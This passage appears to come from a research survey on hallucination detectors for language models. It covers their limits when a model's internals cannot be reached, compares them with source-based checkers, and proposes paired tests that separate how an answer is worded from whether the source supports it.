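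The method checks whether content is true of the world, not whether a supplied document supports it. A correct "2016" that the source omits would count as sound. The classifier could also miss an error in "driven by exports", because exports are real and the error would be in the causal link. Obeso and colleagues list such errors, and contradictions of a supplied source, as outside the method's main target.

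### Access to probabilities and internals

Scores from open models may not apply to the systems people use, because some detectors can't run on those systems. Closed models don't provide access to their internals, and attention weights can be hard to get even from an open model. Fast software such as FlashAttention processes attention in blocks and never stores the full table of weights, so a detector like Lookback Lens needs slower code or has to recalculate the weights.

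Access to a model's internals matters most when checking whether an output is faithful to a document. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, estimators that use only sampled text were useful for short factual questions but weaker on RAGTruth, where a score based on attention was more promising.

*InterpDetect* gets around the restriction by having an open model read the closed model's answer. Obeso and colleagues' classifiers lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when applied to another model's text. But a classifier with a high AUROC may still make poor decisions at a given threshold. In *Grounding Probes*, the classifier's F1 at the standard threshold was 0.76 overall but only 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers.

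If the source is available, comparing it directly with the answer avoids the access problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested detectors on questions about scientists. A detector modelled on Aiersilan's had an AUROC of 0.65. MiniCheck, which received the scientists' profiles after the model had answered, had 0.81. Another evidence-based check reached 0.99 with complete profiles. The first detector had no profiles, so the comparison is unequal, but it shows how much the evidence can contribute to detection.

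### Pairs that differ only in wording or only in support

Testing whether a detector separates wording from support requires two kinds of pairs. In a support pair, the answer stays the same and the source changes. For example, the answer could be "Revenue rose by 12% in 2025, driven by exports". One version of the source would include the sentence "Exports drove the growth", and the other would replace it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Because the answer is identical in both cases, its length and style cannot help the detector. The sources also need to be equally long because the lookback ratio depends on source length.

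For a wording pair, the source stays the same and the answer changes from "Revenue rose by 12%" to a faithful rewording of the same length, such as "Turnover grew by 12%". If *f* is the detector's suspicion score, researchers could then calculate two differences:

support effect = *f*(unsupported) − *f*(supported)

wording effect = *f*(reworded) − *f*(original)

A good detector would have a large positive support effect and a wording effect near zero. A detector that only measured answer length would show neither effect. A detector that measured copying might show a support effect, but it would also penalize the rewording. Changing the source would allow a fair test of semantic entropy too, because the model would sample its answers from two different prompts. Detectors that use the writing model's internals would be harder to test, since the model would read a supplied answer instead of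 writing its own.

No published dataset seems to apply both kinds of pairs to attention-based detectors. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) comes closest, but it tests programs that compare a summary with its source. It compares how their scores changed after corrections of factual errors and after rewordings by GPT-4 that were intended to preserve the facts. Scores from MiniCheck and another checker, UniEval, changed a lot when a rewording introduced a negation but kept the meaning, as in "costs did not change" for "costs stayed the same" (an invented example). Scores from checkers that use the source can therefore also change when only the wording does.

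Other datasets supply parts of the test. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) inserts exactly one unsupported statement into each text, but it judges support against a reference output. *SummExecEdit* (2024) makes small, controlled edits to summaries because the edits in earlier collections often changed more than the fact in question. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses paraphrases and contrasting claims about the same document to train a detector rather than to test one.

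A test that pairs different wordings of the same claim needs a strict rule for what counts as the same claim. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as having the same factual meaning. But "arguably" is a hedge, so a source may support only the hedged version. A detector that scored the two differently could be right, yet a test built on that rule would count the difference as oversensitivity to wording.
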